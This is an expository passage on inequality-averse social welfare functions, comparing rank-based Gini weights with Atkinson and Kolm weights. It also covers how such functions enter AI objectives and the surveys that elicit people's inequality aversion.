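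Others see this dependence as the reason for using ranks. Araar and Duclos quote Sen's remark that the social value of a person's welfare "should depend crucially on the levels of welfare (or incomes) of others". One reason is that people mind having less than others. If we measure each person's deprivation by their average shortfall from everyone in the group, counting zero for those who have no more than they do, Sen's function equals the mean minus the average deprivation. In X, deprivation is 2.5 for Ana, 1.75 for Ben, 0.25 for Cleo and 0 for Dan. The average is 1.125, and subtracting it from the mean of 3.5 gives 2.375. Araar and Duclos also show that the same function can describe altruism, with each person's wellbeing pulled down to that of the worst-off among a few others they happen to meet.

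Buchak defends rank weights on the ground that the claims of the relatively worse off take priority, a view Buchak calls relative prioritarianism. It doesn't rely on envy or on the idea that inequality is bad in itself. The argument starts from how we should take risks for other people. Suppose an acquaintance's sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly help a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. People may gamble on heat for themselves, but Buchak thinks that when they don't know somebody else's attitude to risk, they should assume the most cautious reasonable one, and so choose ice.

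Suppose a person chooses an allocation with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the four people. A cautious chooser gives more weight to the worse positions, and Buchak holds that it is rational to weight positions by rank in this way. The usual theory, that people should maximise expected welfare, rules this out and leads to the plain sum. This argument for rank-based weights therefore depends on the case for departing from that theory.

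Nebel shows that it also has a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decides what Ana and Ben get under two policies. The first gives them (32, 32) on heads and (56, 24) on tails, and the second gives them (32, 28) and (60, 32). The second is better for each of them, whatever their attitude to risk: Ana gets 32 or 60 instead of 32 or 56, and Ben 28 or 32 instead of 24 or 32. But if we apply Sen's weights to the people and then again to the two sides of the coin, the first policy scores higher, 32 to 31.5. The second gives the group a score of 29 on heads and 39 on tails, and the rule penalises this spread although it makes neither person's prospects worse. This is a problem for Buchak, who wants to justify choices to each person. Somebody who accepts rank weights for other reasons could take an ordinary average of the heads and tails scores, which favours the second policy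 by 34 to 32.

Giving up separability does not necessarily help a person who is the only one left behind. In the earlier example, Ana has 1 and Ben has 10, and the system can change this to 2 and 5. At δ = 3, it makes the change if Cleo and Dan have 1 each and refuses if they have 10 each. Wei's intuition about a lone disadvantaged person calls for the opposite. When the others are rich, the change makes Ben the second-poorest of the four, so his loss weighs heavily.

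### How much loss each family accepts

Atkinson's leaky bucket lets us compare the two families. The table shows the largest share of a small transfer that each judge would accept losing, starting from X.

| Transfer in X | Sen (δ = 2) | δ = 3 | Atkinson (ε = 1) | Atkinson (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (2) to Ana (1) | 29% | 49% | 50% | 75% |
| Cleo (5) to Ben (2) | 40% | 63% | 60% | 84% |
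| Dan (6) to Cleo (5) | 67% | 86% | 17% | 31% |
| Dan (6) to Ana (1) | 86% | 97% | 83% | 97% |

A judge with δ = 3 and one with ε = 1 almost agree about the first two transfers but disagree sharply about the third. Dan has only a fifth more than Cleo, so Atkinson's function assigns little benefit to a transfer between them. Sen's weights fall by 2/16 from each person to the next, so the last step, from 3/16 to 1/16, is the largest in proportion. A designer who has checked a parameter only against transfers to the poor may not notice what it implies for transfers near the top.

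Rank weights do not depend on the size of the gap between two people. If Dan had 600, Sen's function would still allow a loss of 67 per cent on a transfer to Cleo, while Atkinson's at ε = 1 would allow 99 per cent. If Dan had 5.01, Sen's figure would still be 67 per cent for any transfer too small to reverse their order, but Atkinson's would be 0.2 per cent. A system that used rank weights and could only estimate what people have would give very different weights to two people it could barely tell apart.

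Level weights, by contrast, don't depend on how many people lie between the two being compared. Suppose Ana has 1 and Cleo has 5 in a group of 100, and Ana is the poorest. If Cleo is the second-poorest, then under Sen's function a small transfer from Cleo to Ana can lose up to 1 per cent and still raise welfare. If Cleo is the richest, it can lose up to 99.5 per cent. Under Atkinson's function at ε = 1, the limit is 80 per cent in both cases. Which family comes closer to people's own choices is an empirical question.

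Sen's function also lacks the transfer sensitivity of Atkinson's. If Ben gives Ana a quarter of a unit while Cleo gives Dan a quarter, the two changes cancel and the score stays at 2.375. With any δ above 2, the exchange raises the score.

The method used to calculate the extended Gini can matter as much as the choice of δ. A common shortcut uses the covariance between incomes and ranks, but Creedy and Subramanian pass on a warning against using it in practice when δ is above 2. In their own table for ten people, with δ at 6, the shortcut gives an acceptable loss of 4 cents when a dollar moves from the eighth-poorest person to the seventh-poorest. Donaldson and Weymark's full weights give 80 cents.

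### Any weights that fall with rank

Weymark's *Generalized Gini inequality indices* (1981) introduced a wider class, the generalised Ginis, in which the weights can be any numbers that fall from the poorest person to the richest. Sen's function and the Donaldson–Weymark family are special cases. A system with weights of 0.70, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09 changes Ana's 1 and Ben's 10 to 2 and 5 if Cleo and Dan have 10 each, but leaves them unchanged if Cleo and Dan have 1 each. Both choices match Wei's intuition, and no value of δ produces both.

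But someone has to choose three free weights for a group of four and 999 for a group of a thousand, and the weights chosen for four people don't determine the weights for five. The Donaldson–Weymark weights avoid this problem. Araar and Duclos explain that if the weights, counted from the richest down, follow the same series for groups of every size, only the Donaldson–Weymark form leaves the score unchanged when a group merges with an exact copy of itself.

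In one respect, generalised Ginis need less information than Atkinson's or Kolm's functions, because their rankings stay the same whether every amount is doubled or the same amount is added to everyone. With 2 more units each, X and Y score 4.375 and 4.3125 under Sen's function, and with doubled amounts they score 4.75 and 4.625. Rank weights therefore suit test scores whose zero and unit are both arbitrary. More generally, adding the same list of benefits to both options doesn't change their ranking if the list gives richer people at least as much as poorer ones. If a second programme gives the four people 0, 1, 2 and 3 units, X still leads Y by 0.0625.

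Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*, discusses a 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers. It shows that a ranking with this double invariance must be either the sum or leximin if it also satisfies separability, symmetry, monotonicity and a minimal condition of equity. Weakening separability so that it covers an unaffected person only if they also keep the same rank allows rankings between these two. With the transfer principle and continuity, this leads to the generalised Ginis.

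Sakamoto doubts that the double invariance is worth its drawbacks. The usual test treats (1, 5) in dollars and (100, 500) in yen as different distributions, although they are the same at 100 yen to the dollar. If a formula includes the currency as an input, it can convert the amounts before applying a curve, and so take account of how poor people are as well as their rank. This is a good reply for money, but it doesn't help with test scores, where nobody knows what a unit is worth.

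### Using rank and amount together

Araar and Duclos describe such a combination. They apply Atkinson's curve to each amount and then the Donaldson–Weymark weights to the results. The equally distributed equivalent is

E = (w₁x₁^(1−ε) + … + wₙxₙ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

where w₁ to wₙ are the rank weights. Setting δ to 1 gives Atkinson's function, and setting ε to 0 gives Donaldson and Weymark's. A different index from 1981, in Berrebi and Silber's *Weighting income ranks and levels*, had already covered the indices of Atkinson, Kolm and Gini as special cases.

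Araar and Duclos quote Elchanan Ben Porath and Itzhak Gilboa, for whom the most salient drawback of generalised Ginis is that the effect of a transfer depends only on the order of incomes, not their levels. The hybrid answers this complaint by making the effect depend on levels too. With δ = 2 and ε = 1, the acceptable loss on a transfer from Dan to Cleo is 72 per cent if Dan has 6 and 99.7 per cent if he has 600. The hybrid is still not separable, because it keeps the rank weights, and adding the same amount to everyone can once again change how it ranks distributions.

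The two parameters reinforce each other. Setting δ = 2 or ε = 1 alone favours X, but setting both favours Y, by 2.25 to 1.88. With δ at 2, an ε of about 0.13 is enough to favour Y, compared with 1.25 when weights don't depend on rank. A designer who takes δ from one study and ε from another would thus get a system more averse to inequality than the respondents in either.

Estimating both δ and ε from the same people requires more than one kind of question. Someone who picks Y over X could have δ = 3 and ε = 0, or δ = 1 and ε = 1.5, or δ = 2 and ε = 0.15. To tell these people apart, a survey has to change what an unaffected person has, or widen a gap while keeping everyone's rank the same.

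## How a welfare function enters an AI system's objective

Suppose a designer has chosen Atkinson's function and a value of ε, and wants software that plans food deliveries to use them. A prediction model first estimates how much each person would receive under each delivery plan. The software then applies the function to each plan's estimates to get a score, and picks the plan with the highest score. If there are too many plans to check, the designer can use the score as a reward in training, so that a model learns to propose high-scoring plans.

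Berdoz and Wattenhofer build a welfare function into the objective of an agent that sets public policy over many years. The agent has a model of how society changes after each action. It estimates everyone's utility in each possible next state, combines these utilities with a power mean, and adds up the results over time, giving later years less weight. They call an agent aligned if it always takes the action with the highest expected total. Alignment therefore depends on the power mean's exponent and on the utility estimates.

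### How each step can undo the one before

Poor estimates of well-being can cancel the weight the designer chose. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026), six language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories from their survey profiles. All six understated how much life satisfaction varies among people with similar incomes, by 24 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 60 per cent (GPT-5.6 Luna).

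For example, suppose a predictor halves everyone's distance from the average. X = (1, 2, 5, 6) is then predicted as (2.25, 2.75, 4.25, 4.75), and Y = (2, 2, 3, 4) as (2.375, 2.375, 2.875, 3.375). Y ranks higher than X once ε passes 1.25 on the true amounts, but only once ε passes about 13 on the predicted ones. A designer who sets ε at 2 to get Y will therefore get X, the same choice a system that counted only the total would make.

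Like the survey answers, the predictions varied more among poorer people than among most richer ones. They slightly exaggerated the differences between income groups, with average satisfaction rising by 0.24 to 0.28 points for each step on a ten-step income scale, compared with 0.22 in the survey. A system that relied on them would identify poor groups but miss many of the unhappiest people within each group. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a predictor that makes its best guess for each profile gives the same number to everyone who shares that profile. Stretching the predictions would restore the overall spread but wouldn't show who is at the bottom.

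A function that is averse to inequality also gives more weight to errors about the worst-off. At ε = 2, Y scores 2.53 and X scores 2.14. If the system overestimates Dan's share of X by 1 unit, X's score rises only to 2.17. The same error about Ana, the worst-off person, raises it to 2.93, so the system wrongly ranks X above Y. Searching through thousands of plans makes the problem worse, because the plan that scores highest is often one whose benefits were overestimated.

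Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a nearly optimal policy exists if the agent's model of society is accurate enough, but the accuracy required is high. For example, if utilities span 1 unit, each year counts for 90 per cent of the one before, and the designer accepts a shortfall of a tenth of the possible range, the model must get the probability of an event with even odds right to within about 0.025 percentage points. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model may be enough. They recognise that the condition is hard to meet in practice and offer a weaker safeguard, which blocks any action that might lead to a state from which even the best policy would be unsatisfactory.

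An agent may be able to ask only some people about their utilities. If its objective is the sum of utilities, the error shrinks as the sample grows. Under maximin, the agent can be sure of the answer only if the sample includes the worst-off person, and a random sample of 1,000 people from a million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that person.

The order of the steps also matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan tosses a coin to decide whether Ana gets 5 units and Ben 1, or the reverse. Another plan guarantees each of them 2.5. If the software averages over the coin toss first, each person's expected amount is 3 units, and the software picks the coin toss at any ε. If it applies the function to each outcome and then averages, the coin toss scores 2.24 at ε = 1, and the software picks the guaranteed 2.5. *When to Ask a Question* takes the second approach, as do Berdoz and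 Wattenhofer. People can reasonably care about equal chances or about equal results, and a survey with questions only about guaranteed amounts doesn't settle which one the system should use.

### Income, wellbeing and reward

An inequality aversion parameter is specific to the quantity that people had in mind when they answered. An answer about income may reflect a dislike of inequality, or only the belief that a pound does less for the rich. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) notes that when economists estimate a welfare function over income, they usually attribute its curvature to the diminishing value of money, which makes the underlying function a plain sum of wellbeing. The same study estimated a parameter of 0.48 for inequality in life satisfaction, where that explanation doesn't apply.

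Suppose that wellbeing is the square root of income and that a judge's parameter for wellbeing is 0.48. An income x then contributes in proportion to x^0.26, so the judge's parameter for income is 0.74. Another judge might care only about total wellbeing but believe that the value of extra money falls faster as income rises. That judge's parameter for income could also be 0.74, so the two judges cannot be distinguished by their answers about income alone.

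If a designer takes 0.74 from such a survey and applies it to estimates of wellbeing, the diminishing value of money is counted twice. On the square-root assumption, the system behaves as if the parameter for income were 0.87. For parameters above 1, the effective parameter is too low instead of too high. A person with a parameter of 1.4 for amounts prefers Y to X, but a system that applies 1.4 to the square roots of those amounts has an effective parameter of 1.2 and chooses X. Atkinson's function compares ratios, and taking square roots shrinks them. In X, Dan has 6 times as much as Ana, but the square root of his amount is only 2.4 times the square root of hers.

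Wellbeing is also harder to measure than income. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with lives in perfect health and with perfect social relations, but on different incomes, to find the income at which the two would be equally good. Respondents could answer "Don't know", and for the 26 per cent who did, the answers gave a range of incomes instead of a single figure. They show that any measure that meets four plausible conditions must take a weighted average of the two ends of the range, but that the conditions do not determine the weight.

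The choice of weight had large effects. Only 42 per cent of the people in the bottom tenth when ranked by the lower end of their range were still there when ranked by the upper end, and the Gini coefficient moved by up to five points. Two-thirds of those in the bottom tenth by the lower end had answered "Don't know", and they had higher incomes than the others in that group. A system that gives priority to the worst-off and uses the lower end because it seems cautious would therefore send much of its help to people who are unsure about their lives, ahead of people whose lives are clearly bad.

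Many AI systems learn a reward rather than income or wellbeing. The reward is a number that a programmer infers from which of two options a person picks. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard model of such choices, in which the probability of picking an option depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The person picks the option with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1, and 88 per cent of the time when it is 2. Adding 10 to all of a person's rewards changes none of these probabilities, so no number of choices can reveal whether that person's rewards should all be 10 higher.

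Atkinson's ranking can change when the same constant is added to everyone's amount. At ε = 5, X = (1, 2, 5, 6) scores 1.39 and Y = (2, 2, 3, 4) scores 2.31, so Y ranks higher. If we add 10 to everyone's amount, X scores 12.75 and Y scores 12.62, so X ranks higher. Learned rewards can also be negative, and at ε = 0.5 the function then requires the square root of a negative number.

Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards does not change how Kolm's function and the rank-based functions rank outcomes. But if a programmer fits a separate model to each person's choices, each model has its own constant. If 10 is added only to Ana's rewards, she appears to be the richest of the four, and the Donaldson–Weymark function at δ = 3 reverses its ranking and places X (3.47) above Y (2.67). The unit of reward may not be comparable between people either, because a person who answers carelessly will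 seem to have smaller differences between rewards, and so to care less about the outcome, than a person who answers consistently.

### What each comparability assumption allows

Whether a function is usable therefore depends on what the designer can assume about comparisons between people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list the options, following a 1980 paper by the economist Kevin Roberts. The table covers the main cases on their list, adds the rank-based functions and Kolm's function, and gives the product (Atkinson's function at ε = 1) its own row.

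| What the numbers tell us | Example | Functions with a stable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only how each person ranks the options | Votes | None that treats people equally |
| Who is better off than whom, but not by how much | Rough judgements of need | Maximin, leximin |
| Gains in a common unit, with a separate unknown zero for each person | Separately learned rewards, if their units match | Sum |
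| Amounts with a true zero, with a separate unknown unit for each person | Ratings out of 10 that people use differently | Product |
| Amounts on one scale with an arbitrary unit and zero | Test scores | Sum, maximin, leximin, Sen, Donaldson–Weymark |
| The same, with a fixed unit | Rewards with one shared constant | The same, and Kolm |
| Amounts on one scale with a true zero | Money, food | Sum, maximin, leximin, Sen, Donaldson–Weymark, Atkinson at any ε |

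For a scale with an arbitrary unit and zero, Berdoz and Wattenhofer list only the sum, the minimum and the maximum as giving stable rankings, but the generalised Ginis do too. A stable ranking needn't be fair, since the maximum counts only the best-off person.

Learned rewards usually belong in the third row at best, so they support only the sum. Anyone who applies a curved function to them has to choose a zero separately, for example by setting some default outcome to 0 for everyone. That choice is a moral judgement, because it implies that Ana and Dan are equally well off at the default.

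### Maximising the total within limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the unknown constants by measuring only gains and losses. They compare each person's welfare under a model with what that person would get if a coin toss settled every choice, so the constant cancels. They then maximise a weighted sum of these gains, with a floor that no individual's result may fall below.

Their main theorem makes this easy to compute. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of those features. A model's consequences then reduce to one list of numbers, which they call its impact, giving how far the model's choices move each feature on average compared with a coin toss. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these numbers. A floor on one person's welfare rules out some of the possible impacts, and finding the best one that remains is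 a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. The theorem also shows how to find a model that produces a chosen impact.

In a single choice between X and Y, a coin toss gives the four people 1.5, 2, 4 and 5 units on average. Compared with the coin toss, always choosing X gives Ana half a unit less and Cleo and Dan 1 unit more each, so X has the highest total. If nobody may do worse than under the coin toss, the system must toss the coin, because Ana loses from X while Cleo and Dan lose from Y. If each person may lose up to a quarter of a unit, the system picks X three times out of four.

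Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a solution of this kind always maximises some weighted sum, with extra weight for the people whose floors bind. In this example, Ana's weight is exactly 4 times everyone else's, the weight at which X and Y tie. Designers who set floors are therefore also choosing inequality weights, even if they would rather not.

The floors protect the people who lose most from the system's choices, who may not be the people who have least. Setting the floor as high as possible for everyone again gives the coin toss, even though it sounds like maximin, which picks Y when applied to the amounts. A system that makes many choices allows some balancing, because the floor applies to a person's average over all of them, so Ana can lose in one and gain in another.

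Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on choices people made about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the answers of language models. The last set covered 2,387 people. Maximising the total left some participants worse off than a coin toss would, and so did the standard method of pooling everybody's feedback. Floors removed these losses but lowered the average somewhat, because of a small number of people whose floors were binding. In the kidney and trolley data, however, participants were choosing on behalf of others. A loss there means the system went against a participant's opinion, so the floors don't protect the patients. The guarantees also hold only as far as the chosen features capture what people care about. The paper leaves open who should set the floors.

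### Adding people's own aversion to the objective

In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024) let recipients influence the objective. A designer normally asks people how much they value each item and maximises the total. Here, people also report how much they dislike inequality, and the designer adjusts their values for this before maximising the total.

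The adjustment comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Each person has one parameter for disliking being behind and another for disliking being ahead. A person's adjusted value is their own utility, minus the first parameter times their average shortfall from the others, minus the second parameter times their average lead over the others.

If all four people have the same two parameters, which sum to s, the adjusted total is 14 − 6s for X and 11 − 2.33s for Y. The two tie when s is about 0.82. When s is 0.75, the adjusted total is exactly four times Sen's function, so the rule is rank-based. In a large group, s would have to reach 1 to match Sen. Shirali and colleagues assume that each parameter is below one half, so in their objective s can approach 1 but not reach it.

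When people's parameters differ, the objective depends on who holds which opinion. Nobody has less than Ana or more than Dan, so her dislike of being ahead and his dislike of being behind have no effect. If they swapped opinions, the objective would change, although the set of opinions would be the same. The method therefore treats aversion to inequality as part of a person's own welfare. A survey that measures this aversion doesn't measure how the person would divide things among others as an impartial judge, and vice versa.

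Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss in the ordinary total grows at most in proportion to inequality aversion, however many people take part. The gain in the adjusted total can be many times larger than this loss. This is less impressive because the new allocation maximises the adjusted total, so the gain can never be negative. More worryingly, one person's utility can fall by a factor that grows with the number of participants.

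### What models do without an explicit function

A designer can also tell a language model to be fair instead of specifying a welfare function. Shi and colleagues did roughly this in a benchmark where 20 models from 2025 assigned tasks to 12 smaller models. The prompt made each of the 20 models the mayor of a small town and told it to assign work "fairly and efficiently", without giving a formula. After each assignment, the model received the current Gini coefficient and the return on investment, meaning the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost.

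Shi and colleagues scored the models over 63 cases by (1 − Gini) × return on investment. DeepSeek-V3 came first with 30.1, and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting came last with 18.0. Only five models beat choosing recipients at random, which scored 27.6. A rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest tasks so far scored 36.5, more than any model.

The formula looks like Sen's function, which multiplies the mean by 1 − G, but it mixes two quantities, since the Gini coefficient describes how the tasks are spread and the return describes the output they produce. Shi and colleagues chose multiplication so that a model couldn't score well while neglecting either factor. They didn't ask anybody how much output an equal spread of work is worth, and the ranking depends heavily on the answer. If we square the fairness factor and recalculate from the reported averages, random assignment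 beats all 20 models. If we square the return instead, Claude Sonnet 4 overtakes DeepSeek-V3 for first place.

Some of the low scores reflect poor estimates of recipients' returns more than a preference for efficiency. Each model started with a table of the recipients' results on standard tests. Grok-4's assignments followed those initial ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.88, but their correlation with the recipients' actual returns was only 0.26. A model that gives more weight to good initial ratings than to poor later returns creates inequality without producing much output.

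In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 a more realistic task. In April 2026, they had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas with 72 sub-categories. On average, the models gave pensions 15 per cent in Spain and 14 per cent in Germany, whereas European countries spend 40 to 45 per cent. They gave housing about four times its real share. Only Claude adapted its budget much to the country.

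Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán read this as an implicit social policy that all four models share. Part of the pattern may come from the form the models had to fill in. Pensions had 5 of the 72 lines, so an even split would give them 7 per cent, and GPT-4o gave them 8. The form also included education, justice and the environment, although the reference shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing already add up to most or all of a real social budget. Real budgets also reflect legal promises to pensioners, so an allocation that departs from those budgets isn't necessarily a mistake. Without a stated objective, it is hard to tell whether a model favours the young, spreads money evenly over the lines it is given, or lacks accurate information about what pensions cost.

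Newer models don't clearly come closer to people's judgements. On Han and colleagues' pirate-treasure questions, GPT-5.6-Terra, from 2026, matched the human answers 61 per cent of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4-14B matched them 67 per cent of the time. These questions concern a recipient's own share, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would divide things among others. Han and colleagues also trained two of the smaller models on the human answers, and the result matters for anyone who hopes to use such training instead of a formula. The models improved mainly by learning to give the most common human answer, and they no longer reflected the disagreement among the people who had answered.

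## Questionnaires that ask people to state the trade-off

A designer can ask people almost directly for the value of ε in Atkinson's function. One way is to run Atkinson's leaky-bucket test in reverse, by asking people how large a loss they would accept in a transfer and calculating the ε that their answer implies.

### The leaky bucket

Suppose a planner takes one small unit from a person who has r, and a share l of it is lost before the rest reaches a person who has p. With Atkinson's weights, the richer person's loss lowers welfare by r^(−ε), and the poorer person's gain raises it by (1 − l) × p^(−ε). At the largest acceptable loss the two are equal, so 1 − l = (p/r)^ε, and

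l = 1 − (p/r)^ε

Taking logarithms and solving for ε gives

ε = ln(1 − l) / ln(p/r)

Suppose a respondent looks at X = (1, 2, 5, 6) and would accept losing up to 60 per cent of a small transfer from Cleo, who has 5, to Ana, who has 1. Then 1 − l is 0.4 and p/r is 0.2, so ε is ln 0.4 / ln 0.2, or 0.57. This is well below 1.25, so the respondent should prefer X to Y = (2, 2, 3, 4).

The formula turns small differences between high answers into large differences in ε. For the same pair of people, accepted losses of 90, 95 and 99 per cent give ε values of 1.43, 1.86 and 2.86. Few people have a settled view on whether 95 or 99 per cent is too much, and many will pick a round number.

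A single answer also can't show whether the respondent judges by amounts or by ranks. Sen's function allows a loss of 57 per cent between Cleo and Ana, and the formula above would give ε = 0.53 for that answer. A second question, about Cleo and Dan, who has 6, would distinguish the two, because Sen's function allows a loss of 67 per cent there and Atkinson's, with ε = 0.53, allows only 9 per cent. Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, put leaky-bucket questions to students in Australia and Israel and fitted three kinds of welfare function to the answers. The one based on the Gini coefficient generally fitted best.

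Their estimates of ε were low, with a median between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.15, a judge would accept losing at most 21 per cent of a transfer from Cleo to Ana. A published comment, *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objected that the experiment gave the students no way to perceive inequality as the Atkinson or Gini measures define it, and that it forced them to answer as if they liked inequality. If the second objection is right, the design partly explains the low values.

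For *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007) posted a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 Finns in 2006, and 45 per cent replied. They asked whether people would support a higher tax on those with more than 3,300 euros a month to benefit those with less than 800. They explained that only part of each 100 euros would reach the poor, because high earners might work less and administration would cost something. Each person was given one of four figures for that part: 50, 25, 6 or 1.50 euros, which match an ε of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. They could answer yes, no or don't know.

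Answering yes or no is easier than naming a percentage, but each answer gives only a bound on ε. A person who says yes to 25 euros has an ε of at least 1, and Pirttilä and Uusitalo have to infer the median from how support falls across the four versions. Support was 30 per cent when 50 euros arrived and 24 per cent when 1.50 arrived. Because only a minority said yes even at the smallest leak, they put the median ε below 0.5, in line with the students' answers.

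That conclusion takes the answers too literally. The sum reaching the poor fell by 97 per cent between the first version and the last, yet support fell by only six points. Many respondents were probably judging whether the state should tax the rich to pay the poor, and paying little attention to the leak. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suspect that some people support fair wages but oppose unconditional transfers to people who don't work. Someone who rejects the transfer for that reason may still have a high ε.

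Self-interest affected the answers too. Among respondents whose own income would have risen, 40 per cent supported the transfer, compared with 10 per cent of those who would have paid for it. Unlike Atkinson's judge, who stands outside the distribution, the Finnish respondents were judging a tax in their own country.

### Rating a gain at each level

Another design asks people directly for the weights, without using a transfer. For *What is the public's social welfare function?*, the economists Richard Layard and Ekaterina Oparina had YouGov survey 2,068 adults in August 2025. The sample was representative of the UK by age, gender, social grade and ethnicity. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw how the UK population answers the same question and read that public budgets are too limited to help everybody.

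The main question was how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point, depending on where that person starts. The importance of the step from 2 to 3 was fixed at 100 units. Respondents rated each of the seven higher steps, up to the step from 9 to 10, on a slider from 0 to 100. Layard and Oparina started at 2 because only about 1 per cent of people in the UK report a lower score, which makes such lives hard to imagine.

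The table gives the median rating for each step, next to the weights from two curves drawn through the ratings for the steps from 3 to 4 and from 9 to 10.

| Step | Median rating | Atkinson, ε = 0.48 | Kolm, κ = 0.088 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 101 | 91 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 | 76 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 65 | 70 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 60 | 64 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 | 58 |
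| 8 to 9 | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Two of these ratings are enough to calculate the parameter. Under Atkinson's function, a gain for someone at 3 counts (9/3)^ε times as much as a gain for someone at 9. The ratings for these gains are 83 and 49, so 3^ε = 83/49 = 1.69, and ε = ln 1.69 / ln 3 = 0.53/1.10 = 0.48. Layard and Oparina get the same figure from all seven ratings of every respondent. They regress the logarithm of each rating on the logarithm of the starting level, and ε is the negative of the slope.

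The hand calculation also shows that Atkinson's curve, which passes through the two end points, runs below four of the five ratings in between, by about 9 points at the step from 6 to 7. Kolm's curve is never more than about 5 points off after the fixed step. The value of ε depends on how the steps are numbered. If the scale ran from 1 to 11, the same ratings would give 0.58, while κ would stay the same. Layard and Oparina assume that life satisfaction, like income, has equal steps and can be compared between people. Their evidence for equal steps is that people's answers are about equally consistent at all points of the scale when researchers ask twice. This doesn't show that 0 is a true zero, which Atkinson's function also needs.

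The figure of 0.48 comes from a median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute errors. An ordinary regression, which estimates the mean, gives 0.62 because a minority rated the higher steps very low. Layard and Oparina prefer the median because they think the median voter's view should be decisive. The main estimate leaves out the fixed step, and including it lowers the median figure to 0.39. The main estimate also drops 353 ratings of zero, which have no logarithm, and recoding them instead gives 0.42.

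Many people didn't follow the question, which is more worrying. Afterwards, 21 per cent said it had made no sense at all, and 27 per cent said it had made complete sense. The estimate is −0.10 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. People who struggled tended to give every step the same rating, and the paper concludes that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality.

That is plausible, but a convinced utilitarian would also give equal ratings, and might well find it odd to be asked how much less a happier person's gain is worth. Excluding these answers would remove some real utilitarians along with the confused respondents. It would also tilt the sample towards graduates, who found the question clearer. The slider creates a bias in the other direction. The lowest step is already set at the maximum of 100, so respondents could rate a gain for a happy person far below a gain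 for somebody at 2, but not above it.

Aversion varied with respondents' own satisfaction, age and income. It was between 0.48 and 0.57 among those who rated their satisfaction at 7 or less, 0.32 at 8, 0.24 at 9 and 0.14 at 10. By age, it was 0.55 among people under 35 and 0.36 among those aged 55 and over, although this gap almost disappears in the estimates based on the mean. By household income, it was 0.54 among respondents with £60,000 or more and 0.44 among those with less than £20,000. The usual finding for income inequality is the opposite, with richer people minding it less than poorer people do. Perhaps people find it easier to favour the worse-off when the question isn't about their own money. The estimates for England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland did not differ significantly.

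Layard and Oparina apply the weights to two policies that cost the same. Policy A raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and policy B raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. If all gains count equally, B is better. With the median ratings as weights, A scores 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 and B scores 1,500 × 50 = 75,000, so A is better. With Atkinson's function, A is better when ε is above 0.29. The estimates of ε for people who rate their own satisfaction at 9 or 10 are below 0.29, so a system that used their weights would choose B.

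### Giving up years of healthy life

Health economists have asked how much of a population's total health people would give up to narrow the gap between the healthiest and the least healthy. Many recent surveys adapt the questionnaire from *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016). Respondents choose repeatedly between two government programmes that cost the same.

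*Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) uses a version in which the healthiest fifth of the population can expect 74 years of healthy life and the least healthy fifth 62. Years in poor health count for less, so 70 years in good health followed by 10 at half quality count as 75 healthy years. Programme A gives the healthiest fifth 7 more years and the least healthy fifth 3 more. Programme B always gives the healthiest fifth 3 more years, while its gain for the least healthy fifth falls by one year per question, from 8 in the first to 2 in the seventh.

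A respondent who cares only about the total picks B in the first question, finds the programmes equally good in the second, where each adds 10 years, and picks A from then on. Suppose another respondent picks B in the first four questions and A in the last three. This person switches when B's gain for the least healthy falls from 5 years to 4, and the researchers take the midpoint, 4.5. With that gain, B adds 7.5 years in total, so the respondent is willing to give up 2.5 years for a smaller gap.

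The researchers set ε to the value at which the two programmes have the same equally distributed equivalent. Programme A leads to (81, 65) and programme B to (77, 66.5), and a numerical search gives ε = 5.36. At that value, a small gain for somebody with 62 years counts (74/62)^5.36 ≈ 2.6 times as much as the same gain for somebody with 74.

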